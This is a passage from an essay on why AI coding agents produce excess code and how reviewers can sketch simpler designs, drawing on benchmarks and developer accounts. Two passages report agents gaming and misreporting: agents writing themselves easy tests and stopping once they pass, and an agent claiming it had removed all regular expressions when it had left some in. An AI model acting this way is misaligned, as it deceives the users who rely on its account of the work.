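Developers seem a less likely cause. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 automated judges with developers' real choices between two models' answers. In chat, the judges tended to prefer longer explanations of code, while the developers tended to prefer shorter ones. In one editing task, the developer chose the less robust version with more comments, while the judge chose the more robust version.

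Developers don't always want the shortest code. In a completion task from the same study, the developer picked the version that spelled out the starting case, while five of eight judges picked the more compact one. The study fits statistical models to past choices, so its evidence is correlational, and much of it concerns explanations, which aren't part of the program. Neither study shows which ratings any company used to train a coding agent. Padding can impress a model judge, but it is unknown whether that is why today's agents pad their output.

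### A habit of adding

People also tend to add things when removing something would be simpler. *More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) summarises experiments from 2021 in which Adams and colleagues asked participants to stabilise a Lego structure, improve a miniature golf course, make a grid symmetrical or rewrite a summary. Participants often added parts even when removing some would have taken fewer steps.

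The usual explanation for the bias toward adding is that people think of additions first and stop searching once they have an answer that works. One result supporting this is that participants removed things more often when the instructions mentioned removal as an option. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* (Uhler, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one later team replicated the bias and another replicated it to a lesser extent.

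Language models could pick up the habit of adding from text, since English uses words like "add" and "more" more often than "subtract" and "less". Santagata and De Nobili asked several models to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always wrote "abba" rather than "bb". When asked to make towers of five and four bricks equal, it always added a brick, whereas Llama 3.1 70B removed one 98 per cent of the time. Whether a model favours adding or removing can therefore depend on the model and the task. Adding was not a mistake in these puzzles, since either answer takes one step.

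Uhler and colleagues asked people and models to make a grid symmetrical and to change a text. In some versions, removing took less work than adding. People then added less often than when both took equal work, while GPT-4 added more often. The newer GPT-4o also added less often with the text, but the difference in work didn't affect its choices with the grid. Overall, both models added more than people did.

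Ebrahimi and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 real code changes that consist only of deletions. They gave each model the whole file and asked it to remove the unwanted code. Of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 79 per cent correct, and the weakest got 18 per cent. The researchers chose hard cases, each with at least three separate places to cut, so models probably fail less often on everyday deletions. In most failures, the model left some of the unwanted code in place.

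To test whether training data matters, they then trained a model with 7 billion parameters twice by the same recipe, and the second time they added 12,821 examples of deletion, about 0.7 per cent of the training text. Incomplete deletions fell from 80.4 to 66.5 per cent, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model solved rose from 25.4 to 30.7 per cent. However, the share of attempts that deleted too much also rose, from 10.6 to 16.8 per cent. Since the two runs differed only in the added examples, this is causal evidence that training data matters, though from a single small model.

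This experiment also comes closest to testing another popular theory, that agents copy the style of tutorials and production code. Tutorials show every step in full. Production code has to handle bad input from strangers, so it contains many checks, and a model that learned from it may put the same checks into a ten-line script. If the theory is right, the surplus code should be code that would make sense somewhere else, and much of it does look like that. But the deletion experiment shows only that the mix of examples affects editing habits. To show that tutorials or production code in particular cause the surplus, someone would have to vary the amount of each in the training data.

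### Requests and repositories with gaps

Users who ask for a function that finds the largest number in a list seldom specify whether the list can be empty. The agent has to guess, and it can interpret the omission as a request for robust code. If so, the wording of a request should affect how much code the agent writes.

Some evidence supports this. When Uhler and colleagues replaced a neutral verb in the instruction with a positive one, both GPT models added more in the text task, though not detectably in the grid task. On code, *Beyond Passing Tests* found that a general instruction to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability issues counted by an automatic analyser on every model tested, while complexity hardly changed. These controlled comparisons show that wording has effects, but an issue count doesn't measure code size. SlopCodeBench's longer list of specific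 things to avoid had the opposite effect. It is still an inference that ordinary requests, which don't mention quality, trigger the robust reading.

An agent can also write unneeded code because it has read only part of the repository. If it hasn't read the code that creates orders, for example, it adds a check for a missing total even though every order has one. It also can't reuse a function it hasn't found, although agents sometimes duplicate functions they have read.

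If incomplete reading were the main cause, the excess should shrink once the agent has the relevant code in front of it. Ebrahimi and colleagues examined 197 tasks that five agents had all solved, and asked how close each agent came to the lines that the developers had deleted:

| How close the agent's edits came | Share of the developers' deletions |
|---|---|
| Edited the right file | 92.5–94.4% |
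| Edited the right function, class or module | 68.1–74.4% |
| Removed the exact line | 44.6–51.6% |

The agents rarely missed the file. Many of the misses happened after they had edited the surrounding function or class. An edit there doesn't prove that the agent had read every line, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The deletion-only benchmark gives firmer evidence because each model had the complete file. Pointing models to the right region raised success by at most 7 percentage points. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines raised its score from 74 to 80.5 per cent, and most of its remaining failures came from deleting too much or adding code. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 97.7 per cent with the same help. So incomplete reading accounts for part of the problem, and how much depends on the model. The experiment covered only deletions within one file and did not test whether giving models the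 rest of the project would eliminate needless checks.

### Harnesses with several roles

Some harnesses divide the work among several calls to a model. One call plans, another writes the code, a third criticises it, and a fourth runs it and repairs failures. Each role has its own instructions and may add code, so more roles should mean more code.

Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared six such arrangements on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each arrangement produced one program per problem with each model, for a total of 1,968 programs. Both models date from 2024, so the study, published in June 2026, provides little direct evidence about current models.

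| Arrangement | Median lines, GPT-4o | Median lines, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 5 | 6 |
| Coder + debugger | 5 | 6 |
| Analyst + coder + debugger | 5 | 6 |
| Analyst + coder | 8 | 10 |
| Analyst + coder + tester | 8 | 9 |
| Analyst + coder + tester + debugger | 8 | 9 |

Here the analyst writes a plan, the tester reviews the code without running it, and the debugger runs it. The three heavier arrangements produced 53 to 60 per cent more source lines than the lighter three, and their code had 33 to 44 per cent higher cyclomatic complexity, but they were no more accurate. For both models, the best pass rates came from the two lighter arrangements that had a debugger but no tester.

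One of the problems is to find the largest element of a list. With GPT-4o-mini, the three lighter arrangements all returned the same two lines, which call Python's built-in `max`. The three heavier ones all returned the same ten lines, with a type check, a guard against an empty list and a hand-written loop. All six answers passed the tests.

The problems and models were the same throughout, so the arrangement must have caused the difference, but it is less clear which part of it did. Adding an analyst to a lone coder lengthened the code, but adding a debugger to that pair brought the length back down. Ashrafi suggests that the debugger simplifies over-elaborate code while repairing it. That doesn't fit the design, in which the debugger acts only on code that fails a visible test. On the largest-element problem, the analyst and coder wrote ten lines that passed the final tests, so the debugger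 presumably had nothing to repair, yet the version with a debugger returned two lines. Some other difference between the arrangements, perhaps in their prompts, probably explains at least part of the result.

The experiment refutes the prediction that every extra role adds code. But it used short, isolated functions, where an agent has no project to search and no earlier code to preserve. A team whose harness uses a planner or critic could still run a few of its own tasks without that role and compare the diffs.

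### How lazy patches become elaborate code

Users complain both that agents write overly elaborate code and that they do as little as they can get away with. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes agents that write themselves an easy test and stop as soon as it passes. Both complaints can be true of the same code, because an agent can investigate too little and still write too much.

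To delete old code safely, an agent has to find out what depends on it. It can skip that work by leaving the code in place and adding a condition that bypasses it, a pattern Ebrahimi and colleagues call "Guard-and-Go". In one of their examples, the developer deleted an obsolete assignment, while the model kept it under an `else`. A language model classified 29 per cent of the passing patches from five agents as Guard-and-Go. The median Guard-and-Go patch was 1.67 times the size of the developer's, but the agents varied widely. Ninety-eight per cent of GLM-4.6's Guard-and-Go patches were larger than the developer's, compared with only 33 per cent of Opus 4.5's.

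Even a patch that is smaller than the developer's can leave the program larger, because it keeps the old path and adds a new one. Ronacher (2026) describes how this builds up in *The Coming Loop*, an essay on leaving agents to run for long periods. Models respond to each local failure by adding another local defence, until the system looks more robust but is harder to understand. His remedy is to make the bad data impossible to write. This is one programmer's experience, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce.

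Suppose the invented shop imports old orders from a spreadsheet, and the import stores their totals as text. Python can't put thousands separators into text, so the confirmation email crashes. Over the next month the shop reports three crashes, and an agent fixes each one where it happens:

```python
total = order.total
if isinstance(total, str):            # crash 1: the total was "12500"
    total = total.replace(",", "")    # crash 2: the total was "12,500"
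    total = total.lstrip("£")         # crash 3: the total was "£12,500"
    total = int(total)
body = f"Total: {format_amount(total)}"
```

The first fix added three lines and the others added one each. Each fix was small, solved a real problem and passed its tests, so a reviewer could reasonably have approved all three. But invoices print the same totals and will crash in the same way. If the agent also repairs invoices, refunds and the monthly report like this, the shop's code will have twenty extra lines in four places, and the next odd format will need four more fixes.

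The alternative is to convert the total once, during the import:

```python
order.total = int(row["total"].replace(",", "").lstrip("£"))
```

Once that line is in place and the orders already stored have been corrected, the email needs only its original line again. To find this solution, the agent has to investigate why a total was text, and the first crash report gives it no reason to look beyond the email. When the second fix arrives, a reviewer who remembers the first crash can ask why the total was text.

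## Looking for a simpler design before reading the lines

A reviewer should look at the design before reading individual lines. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour tightening loops and deleting checks, and cuts a 400-line pull request to 330 lines. If a different design could have met the same request in 30 lines, most of that hour went into code that should not exist. *Navigating a CL in review*, Google's guide for its engineers, also recommends starting with the design ("CL" is Google's term for a proposed change). The reviewer first asks whether the change makes sense, then looks at its main part. The reviewer should send any serious objection to the design immediately, because much of the remaining code may disappear.

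Other advice from Google seems to conflict with this. *Code Review* says that reviewers shouldn't reopen design decisions, which people should already have settled in proposals and meetings. But that assumes people made the decisions. When a developer gives a coding agent a one-sentence prompt, the agent may choose the design during its run, and the pull request is then the first chance anyone has to question it. Konrad and colleagues argued in 2026 that agents make architectural decisions that teams seldom review as architecture. Their argument rests on a survey of tools and a case study with a single run, as *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

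### Making a sketch to compare with the agent's code

A diff contains only the agent's design, so the reviewer has to supply another one to compare it with. A rough sketch is enough:

1. State the requirement in one sentence, without mentioning any part of the agent's solution.
2. Name the data the program already has and the rules that must hold.
3. Sketch a solution in a few lines and guess how long the finished version would be.
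4. Compare it with the agent's code and look for the reason behind any large difference.

It's best to do the first three steps before opening the diff. Metz observes in *The Wrong Abstraction* that people tend to treat existing code as correct and necessary simply because it is there.

Suppose the shop's owner wants payment reminders, and an agent returns 400 lines. The code adds a database table of scheduled reminders. Creating an invoice adds a row, changing the invoice updates the row, paying it deletes the row, and a nightly job sends the reminders that are due.

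The requirement is that customers who haven't paid 14 days after the shop sent an invoice get one reminder. Each invoice already has the date it went out and the date of payment, which stays empty until the customer pays. The rules are that nobody gets a reminder after paying and nobody gets two. With one new field, `reminded_on`, this could be the whole nightly job:

```python
for invoice in invoices:
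    overdue = invoice.sent_on <= today - timedelta(days=14)
    if overdue and not invoice.paid_on and not invoice.reminded_on:
        send_reminder(invoice)
        invoice.reminded_on = today
```

The finished version, including the text of the email and the new field, might take 30 lines, not counting tests. A guess like this can easily be off by a factor of two, so 60 lines from the agent would not be a concern, but 400 lines need an explanation. Here the agent stored a schedule that the program could calculate from dates it already had, and most of the extra code keeps that schedule up to date.

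The sketch may also be too small, since sketches often leave out awkward cases that their writers haven't run into yet. For example, if the program crashes after sending an email but before recording it, the customer gets a second reminder the next night. If the agent's version prevents that, the reviewer should ask the owner whether a second reminder matters. If it does, the sketch needs the extra lines to prevent it before the two versions can be compared fairly.

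The developer who ran the agent can do all this before asking a colleague for a review. On Google's Testing Blog, Tom O'Neill tells developers to step back and rethink the whole thing after the tests pass, before sending the code out.

### When agents patch instead of redesigning

In February 2026, Chen, of New York University, described a missed design in *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*. Chen was building a Python program to analyse code written in a special-purpose language. Among other things, the program had to decide whether a name stood for a variable, a theorem or a definition. The agents, mainly Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5, used regular expressions, which match text by its form. These can find a name, but its form doesn't reliably show what it stands for. When the regular expressions proved insufficient, the agents added heuristics, such as treating any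 word of fewer than three characters as a variable.

Chen then asked the agent about the root cause. When it could identify the cause, it often replied that fixing it would be a lot of work and that it would rather make the simplest fix downstream. When Chen told it to remove all the regular expressions, it left some in but reported that they were all gone. But once Chen outlined a better approach in very general terms, the agent implemented it efficiently. As in Karpathy's account of the thousand lines, the agent could carry out the better design but hadn't proposed it.

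Chen doesn't describe the better approach. The usual one is a parser that first reads the declarations and records what each name stands for:

```python
kind = "variable" if len(word) < 3 else guess_from_pattern(word)   # heuristics
kind = declared[word]                                              # look up the declaration
```

A real version also has to record where each declaration applies, since the same name can mean different things in different places, but the lookup still makes the guesses about spelling unnecessary. A reviewer might have suggested an existing tool for the language, but Chen had no time to learn one.

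Agents can miss a better structure even when a new requirement gives them a clear reason to restructure. Orlanski, in *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, examines the third stage of SlopCodeBench's code-search problem, where the agent must add rules that search by code structure. Orlanski would have let each rule do its own matching, so that the main loop never has to change when a new kind of rule arrives:

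```python
for rule in rules:
    if language in rule.languages:
        yield from rule(text, language)
```

GPT-5.2-Codex instead wrote a function of more than 140 lines that builds its result records in four separate places. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max made the old function skip the new rules and handled them elsewhere, which also left four places to update if the output format changed. Opus 4.5 did better, adding one branch to the existing function and putting the new logic in a separate class. But that 300-line class returned records with a field missing, so the caller had to copy each record field by field to add it. Across all the agents, the concentration of lines in a few functions rose by 16 per cent.

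Orlanski's loop is short partly because it leaves out the matching code, which has to exist somewhere. A fairer comparison is how many places someone must edit to add another rule or output field. He also accepts that a plain chain of "if" statements would be enough, since the tool is unlikely ever to have more than five kinds of rule.

*What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, reports similar trouble with newer models, GPT 5.5 and 5.6. The agents commonly wrote two to three times as much code as necessary and were poor at finding structural simplifications. In one session, the agent wrote a few hundred lines in half an hour, and getting it to shorten and simplify them took four hours. But when the developer asked GPT 5.6 Ultra to look hard at a difficult design problem, it produced a good design that suited the subject. So asking for a better design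 sometimes works even when the reviewer has none to offer. These are one developer's impressions, mostly from Python code, and the post gives no line counts.

A reviewer can also ask for several designs and choose between them. The Pragmatic Engineer's review of John Ousterhout's *A Philosophy of Software Design* endorses his advice to design things twice. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) automated something similar in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*. Their method had a model write eight versions of a rewrite that moved the common parts of several programs into a shared library. It rejected versions that passed fewer tests than the original and kept the one with the shortest "description length". This measures how improbable the code is according to a language model, so plain, predictable code counts as shorter than cryptic code.

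On collections of programming-contest solutions, the method cut description length by 47 per cent and raised the pass rate by about six percentage points. It compressed code 1.6 to 2 times as well as the coding agents of early 2025. But 38 per cent of the functions in the new libraries were used only once, so even a method that rewards compression can leave unnecessary structure.

### Four moves that make code unnecessary

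When a design seems too large but no alternative comes to mind, a reviewer can try changing the way the program represents its data. Suppose an agent records the state of an order in three true-or-false fields:

```python
# before: three fields, eight combinations
if order.shipped and not order.paid: raise ValueError
if order.shipped and order.cancelled: raise ValueError

# after: one field with four possible values
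order.status = "paid"      # or "new", "shipped", "cancelled"
```

The checks existed only to rule out nonsensical combinations, which the single field can't represent. But if the shop needs to know whether a cancelled order had been paid, four values aren't enough.

Another move is to merge special cases. Orlanski gives an example from a SlopCodeBench problem about electronic circuits. Opus 4.5 had written `parse_literal`, a 65-line function that reads numbers. At the next stage, some numbers could contain X, an unknown bit, and the agent copied almost the whole function into a new one of 75 lines. It never merged them, although it added more than 4,500 lines to the program in the remaining stages. Orlanski suggests a single function with an `allow_x` option. An ordinary number is also just a number with no unknown bits, so the old function can call the new one:

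```python
# before: two nearly identical functions, 65 and 75 lines
# after: keep the general one, and replace the other with this
def parse_literal(text):
    value, unknown_bits, width = parse_3val_literal(text)
    if unknown_bits:
        raise CircParseError("X is not allowed here")
    return value, width
```

The original also chooses between two types of error, which this version leaves out.

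Sometimes the code enforces a rule in many places when one part of the program could own it. *Context Before Code* (2026), a report on building two systems with agents, gives tenant isolation as an example, which means keeping each customer organisation's data away from the others. The developers had to audit the generated code systematically and enforce this rule by hand. If the invented shop's software served many shops, the rule could move into the database layer:

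```python
orders = db.orders.filter(shop=user.shop, status="new")   # before: every query names the shop
orders = shop_db.orders.filter(status="new")              # after: shop_db returns only this shop's data
```

In the "before" version, one forgotten `shop=` shows a shop's orders to a competitor, so a reviewer has to check every query in every diff. With `shop_db`, the reviewer instead checks the code that creates it and makes sure nothing bypasses it.

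The largest saving may come from dropping a requirement, but only the person who made the request can agree to that. Suppose the owner wants customers to be able to undo a cancellation for an hour:

```python
order.cancel_at = now + timedelta(hours=1)   # before: also needs an undo page and a timed job
if confirmed: order.cancel()                 # after: ask "Are you sure?" and offer no undo
```

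The owner may have wanted only to prevent accidental cancellations, in which case a confirmation question might be enough.

*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (Sagenschneider, 2026) offers some evidence that requirements determine much of a program's size. Claude Opus 4.8 implemented the same sixty change requests in two architectures under five sets of conditions, with ten runs of each combination. The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7 to 20 per cent, depending on the measure. In one of the architectures, the instructions changed where the complexity was far more than how much there was. This fits a law attributed to the designer Larry Tesler, that every problem has a certain amount of complexity that design can move but not eliminate.

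If Tesler's law holds, large reductions have to come from changing the requirements. But the same model wrote every version, so comparing them would not reveal any excess that it always adds. Much of the finished code also existed before the first request. The complexity that the sixty requests added varied by up to 29 per cent within one architecture. Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, one of the two frameworks compared.

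### Deep modules and wrong abstractions

A simpler design may still need new functions and classes, and the reviewer has to judge whether each one is worth having. Ousterhout offers a test for modules, the parts of a program that have an interface (what a user of the module must know) and an implementation (the code behind it). His chapter *Modules Should Be Deep* says a module should do a lot but have a simple interface for common uses. In the shop, `FormatterFactory` was a shallow module because callers had to learn about the factory and its options, but it saved them only a call to `format_amount`. Ousterhout's lecture notes, *Modular Design*, add that a simple interface matters more than a simple implementation. The reviewer can ask what a caller has to know and what the module saves the caller from knowing. By this test, a long function can be better than five tiny ones that callers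 must combine in the right order.

Awkward interfaces seem to produce extra code. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write libraries that other agents then used to write programs. The researchers examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were longer than an expert's version. In 64 per cent of them, the main reason for the extra code was that the library was too rigid or took too much code to use. In only 14 per cent, the main reason was a missing capability. The agents writing libraries reproduced the design of an established library in 11 of the 15 tasks. For reading command-line options, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable copied the longer of two styles that the human-written library offers.

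GPT-6 Astra then designed the libraries again with extra guidance to start by sketching code that would use the library, include examples that run, and test the design on other agents. The resulting programs scored 6.8 per cent higher for simplicity, though the average cost of designing a library rose from $4.51 to $8.24. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the sketch from the rest of the guidance. A reviewer can still use the idea with little effort by writing the line that a caller would ideally write, then comparing it with what the agent's interface requires.

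Metz explains how a good abstraction goes bad. A programmer moves duplicated code into a shared function. Later someone needs almost the same behaviour, so they add a parameter and a condition. Others do the same until nobody can follow the function:

```python
format_amount(n, for_email=False, short=False, blank_if_zero=False)
```

Her remedy is to copy the function's code back into each caller, delete what that caller doesn't use, and only then look for common parts again. She summarises this as "prefer duplication over the wrong abstraction". A reviewer who sees a new parameter and a new condition in a shared function should ask whether its callers still want the same thing. Orlanski's `allow_x` option is harmless alone but could be the first of several.

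Drapper argues that Metz never objects to making an abstraction in the first place, though some programmers take her rule as a reason to avoid abstractions until they are certain of them. He thinks an abstraction that fits the present need is as right as it can be, since nobody can know whether it will suit future requirements. This agrees with YAGNI, because both judge code by what the program needs now.

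### Why the reviewer has to understand the program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers' main product is their understanding of how the program deals with the world, which he called a theory. Someone who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world, justify that part, and see how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur believed that code and documentation could never fully convey the theory.

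His main example is a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. Group B had the full code, extensive documentation and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the simplicity of the existing structure instead of using what that structure could already do. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

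A coding agent that starts a session with only the code and some documentation is in much the same position as group B. The reviewer then has to do group A's job, which requires knowing the program well or asking someone who does. Naur also argued that a program can be called simple only in comparison with others that could do the same thing. Those alternatives exist only in the programmer's understanding until someone sketches them.

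Reviewers build up this understanding partly by asking questions. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), 31 per cent of human reviewers' comments on human-written code were about understanding it, compared with 17 per cent on agent-written code. The agents' code may have been easier to follow, or reviewers may have seen little point in asking about the intentions behind it. In the second case, reviewers can ask the developer who ran the agent. That developer should be able to explain why each part of the design is there.

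Naur may have underestimated how much documents can convey. In *The Code of Theseus* (2026), agents rebuilt software from design documents recovered from the original code. When they received the architecture as well as the requirements, they divided the program into parts more like the original's. Documents can therefore pass on some of a design, though an agent can reproduce the divisions without knowing the reasons for them. The agents passed as many tests without the architecture as with it, so a reviewer can't rely on tests to show whether an agent followed the intended design.

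### Why no tool can certify the simplest design

No tool can take any program and return the shortest one with the same behaviour. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that. We would change the program so that it prints nothing, then give it to the tool. The tool would return a tiny endless loop, which is easy to recognise, if the program runs forever, and something else if it eventually stops.

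A reviewer can prove that a simpler design exists by writing one that meets the requirement, but no tool can certify, for every program, that no simpler design exists. Rice's theorem also implies that no procedure can correctly decide, in every case, whether two programs are equivalent. The reviewer therefore needs tests or an argument about the particular program to check that the simpler version behaves the same as the agent's. The two versions don't have to match in every respect, because the agent's may do things that nobody asked for.

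These limits apply to programs in general. People can still prove that a particular small program is as short as possible, and tools can still find many improvements. The shortest program also may not be the best choice. Kovačič and colleagues mention Perl golf, a game of writing the shortest possible program in Perl, which famously produces incomprehensible code. A reviewer who fails to find a simpler design hasn't proved that none exists, so it makes sense to set a time limit on the search.

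### Whether sketching uses up the time the agent saved

If reviewers have to design the solution themselves, the agent may seem to have saved them only the typing. The objection has some force, because design can be the slowest part of the work. But a sketch leaves out most of that work, and a simple estimate shows when it pays:

```
sketch if:  chance of finding a simpler design × time it would save > time to sketch
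```

As a hypothetical example, if a sketch takes five minutes and a simpler design would save an hour of reading and rework, sketching saves time on average when it reveals such a design more than once in twelve attempts. The real chance of finding one will vary with the project and the reviewer. For a change of a few lines, reading the code is quicker. A sketch is most useful when the diff is much larger than the reviewer expected from the request.

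The developer can save more by making the sketch before the agent starts and including it in the request. ezyang's *Read Less, Steer More* gives similar advice to junior programmers who found that agents left them with too much code to read. It says they should treat the agent as a very fast typist and make it write the code the way they want. Code is easier to read when the reader has already decided what it should look like. The post makes an exception for people who work out a design by typing code, and says they should keep doing so, at least at first.

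Imposing a design on an agent can make it perform worse. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding structural constraints to a task, such as required layers, lowered the share of tests that agents passed by an average of 27 percentage points. A sketch for an agent should therefore contain only the decisions that matter.

Chen's project took two weeks with agents and close supervision, and Chen estimated that it would have taken about a month without agents. But Chen worked at least 15 hours a day, or about 210 hours in total, while a month of eight-hour working days is about 170 hours. If the estimate is right, the agents brought the finish date forward, but whether they saved any hours depends on how long Chen's days would have been without them.

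In the prompt experiment by Orlanski and colleagues, telling agents to plan first helped less than listing things to avoid. Leaving the planning to the agent would save the reviewer time, but the plan can commit the agent to the wrong design from the start. A reviewer who asks for a plan should therefore compare it with a sketch before the agent writes any code.

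## Checking whether the code already exists

A sound design can still contain parts that somebody has already written. Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs and almost good code* describes a case that was almost missed. The author, a professional programmer, had a frontier model write a routine change of just over 200 lines of Haskell. One 24-line function in it made text from users safe to put in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines sent with a web page or file. A header ends at a line break, so a user who could insert a line break could add their own headers.

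The function removed unprintable characters, including line breaks, and replaced slashes with underscores. Then it percent-encoded the rest, which means writing each byte of an unsafe character as a percent sign and two hexadecimal digits, so that "é" becomes `%C3%A9`. The model wrote this encoder by hand. It listed the characters that could stay as they were, converted the others to hexadecimal, and put a zero in front of any result with only one digit:

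```haskell
padHex t = if Text.length t < 2 then "0" <> t else t
```

Only bytes below 16 have one-digit results, and the function had already removed every character below 32. The zero was never needed.

The author checked the idea and the tests and accepted the code. It worked, and anyone could replace it later without touching the rest of the program. Then the project's automatic checks rejected the change, because no test had run the part of `padHex` that adds the zero, and no test could. Deleting the padding would have satisfied the check, but the encoder would then have given wrong results if anyone ever used it without the filter. The author looked at the whole construction again and called a library function, `urlEncode`, instead:

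```haskell
rfc5987Encode = decodeUtf8 . urlEncode True . encodeUtf8
```

Haskell applies the functions in this line from right to left, so it turns the text into bytes, encodes them, and turns the result back into text. The new version was 15 lines shorter, about 8 per cent of the change.

The author admits that the shorter version encodes more than it has to. RFC 5987, the standard for these header values, allows some characters that `urlEncode` converts. The model's version would leave `R&D!` unchanged, while the author's shorter version would produce `R%26D%21`. Both are legal and decode to the same text, so the shorter code only makes the header value a few characters longer.

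The check exposed the duplication only by luck. It reports code that no test runs, so a hand-written encoder without a dead branch would have passed. Searching for the function's name wouldn't have helped either, because the model had named it after the standard and the library's function is named after URLs.

### How RepoReuse measures missed reuse

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that measures how often agents overlook or ignore existing functions. It has 75 chains of tasks, each five turns long, set in five established Python libraries, including the charting library seaborn. At every turn, the agent receives a description of about three new functions and writes them in a new file. It doesn't remember earlier turns, but all the code it wrote in them is still in the project.

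The researchers used a reference solution to decide what an agent ought to reuse. They had a strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, follow the calls between a library's internal functions and collect a few that belong together. The model then wrote a task and a reference solution that calls those functions. The reuse targets are the existing functions that the reference solution depends on. Some belong to the original library and, from the second turn on, others are functions the agent wrote earlier. The task description never names the library's functions, but it lists the agent's earlier ones and includes a note encouraging the agent to reuse them.

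The three main measures follow the agent from reading to writing:

```
recall      = targets the agent read during this turn / all targets
reuse       = targets the new code calls directly / all targets
duplication = chains with at least one rewritten target so far / all chains
```

Reading a single line of a function's body counts as reading the function. A target counts as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80 per cent of the functions that the target calls. For example, if a target calls five functions to clean and group data, new code that calls four of them but not the target has rewritten it. The rule excludes targets that call fewer than three functions, not counting Python's built-ins, so it would never catch a duplicate of `format_amount`.

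Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses. These are the averages over the eight combinations:

| | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Library targets read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Library targets reused | 64.5% | 61.2% |
| Agent's own earlier functions reused | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Chains with a duplicate | 13.8% | 50.8% |

Agents read far less of the library as the chains went on, but their reuse of it fell by only about three points. Ma and colleagues think that agents learned the calls from their own earlier files, in which case they didn't need to reread the library. The more basic problem is that agents missed over a third of the library targets from the start.

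The decline in self-reuse is harder to excuse. In every combination, the agents read at least 98.9 per cent of their own earlier targets, which the task description also listed, yet by the fifth turn they bypassed almost a third of them. In one chain, the agent had written a function that centres numbers within groups, and the next task asked for summaries of centred numbers. The agent read its earlier function in full but rewrote the grouping and centring instead of calling it. The new file passed all ten tests but had 262 lines, compared with 68 in the reference solution.

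The rise in duplication looks more dramatic than it is, because a chain that contains a duplicate stays in the count for good. If every turn had the same 13.8 per cent chance of producing one, independently of the others, the share after five turns would be:

```
1 − (1 − 0.138)⁵ = 0.52
```

That is close to the 50.8 per cent the researchers found. So the figure is good evidence that duplicates accumulate, but not that agents duplicate more at each turn. SlopCodeBench, too, found that copying accounted for most of the growth in verbosity.

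DeepSeek-v4.1-flash reused the most code in both harnesses and also passed the most tests, so fewer duplicates didn't mean less correct code. But even its better run missed 24.3 per cent of the library targets and 13.6 per cent of its own targets.

Some of these misses may be reasonable decisions. A task can have several good solutions, but an agent lost marks if it took a different route from GPT-5.6 Sol's. The library targets were undocumented internal functions, which many developers avoid because the maintainers may change them without warning. The instructions also forbade changes to existing files, so an agent couldn't do what a developer often would and adapt a function that almost fitted.

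### A list of functions worked better than their full source

Ma and colleagues tested whether agents reuse more code when they know more about their earlier work. They ran one model, Qwen3.7-plus, with three kinds of notes, and the earlier code was in the project every time.

| Notes on earlier turns | Own functions reused | Chains with a duplicate after five turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 89.3% |
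| List of interfaces | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| Full source code | 29.2% | 94.7% |

The list gave each function's name, inputs and return value, and described what it does. Providing the list more than doubled self-reuse, while pasting in the complete source did no better than giving no notes. Pass rates differed by only about two percentage points across the three settings.

The list may have helped because it was short, because it came with a note encouraging the agent to reuse the functions, or both. The researchers point out that only the list had this note, although all three settings included a general suggestion to reuse existing modules "where it makes sense". Testing the full source with the note, or the list without it, would separate the two effects.

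The list also had a drawback. With it, the agent opened about half as many files per turn (13.5 instead of 27.7), and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9 to 50.5 per cent. An agent with a list of helpers seems to look less for helpers that aren't on it. If a project keeps such a list, the reviewer should search hardest in the parts of the code that the list doesn't cover.

### Clones that look nothing like the original

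Researchers sort code clones into four types by how much the copy differs from the original. A Type 1 clone is identical except for spacing and comments. In Type 2 the names or values have changed as well, and in Type 3 someone has also added, removed or altered a few statements. A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code. For the shop's `format_amount`, that might look like this:

```python
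def format_amount(n): return f"{n:,}"       # the original

def add_commas(value): return f"{value:,}"  # Type 2: only the names differ

def add_commas(value):                      # Type 4: same job, different code
    digits, groups = str(value), []
    while digits:
        groups.insert(0, digits[-3:])
        digits = digits[:-3]
    return ",".join(groups)
```

The Type 4 version turns 12500 into "12,500" and would pass the shop's test. But for a refund stored as -500, it prints "-,500", because it counts the minus sign as a digit. Copying and pasting a function at least gives a developer code that people have already used. Rewriting it can introduce new mistakes, and the clone is harder to find because it shares almost no text with the original.

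In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) expected agents to produce mostly Type 4 clones and built a measure to detect them. A model turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar lists. The researchers compared each new function in a pull request with every function already in the project and used the highest similarity as the score. They tried to exclude functions that a developer had only moved or renamed. In 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building agents, the average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

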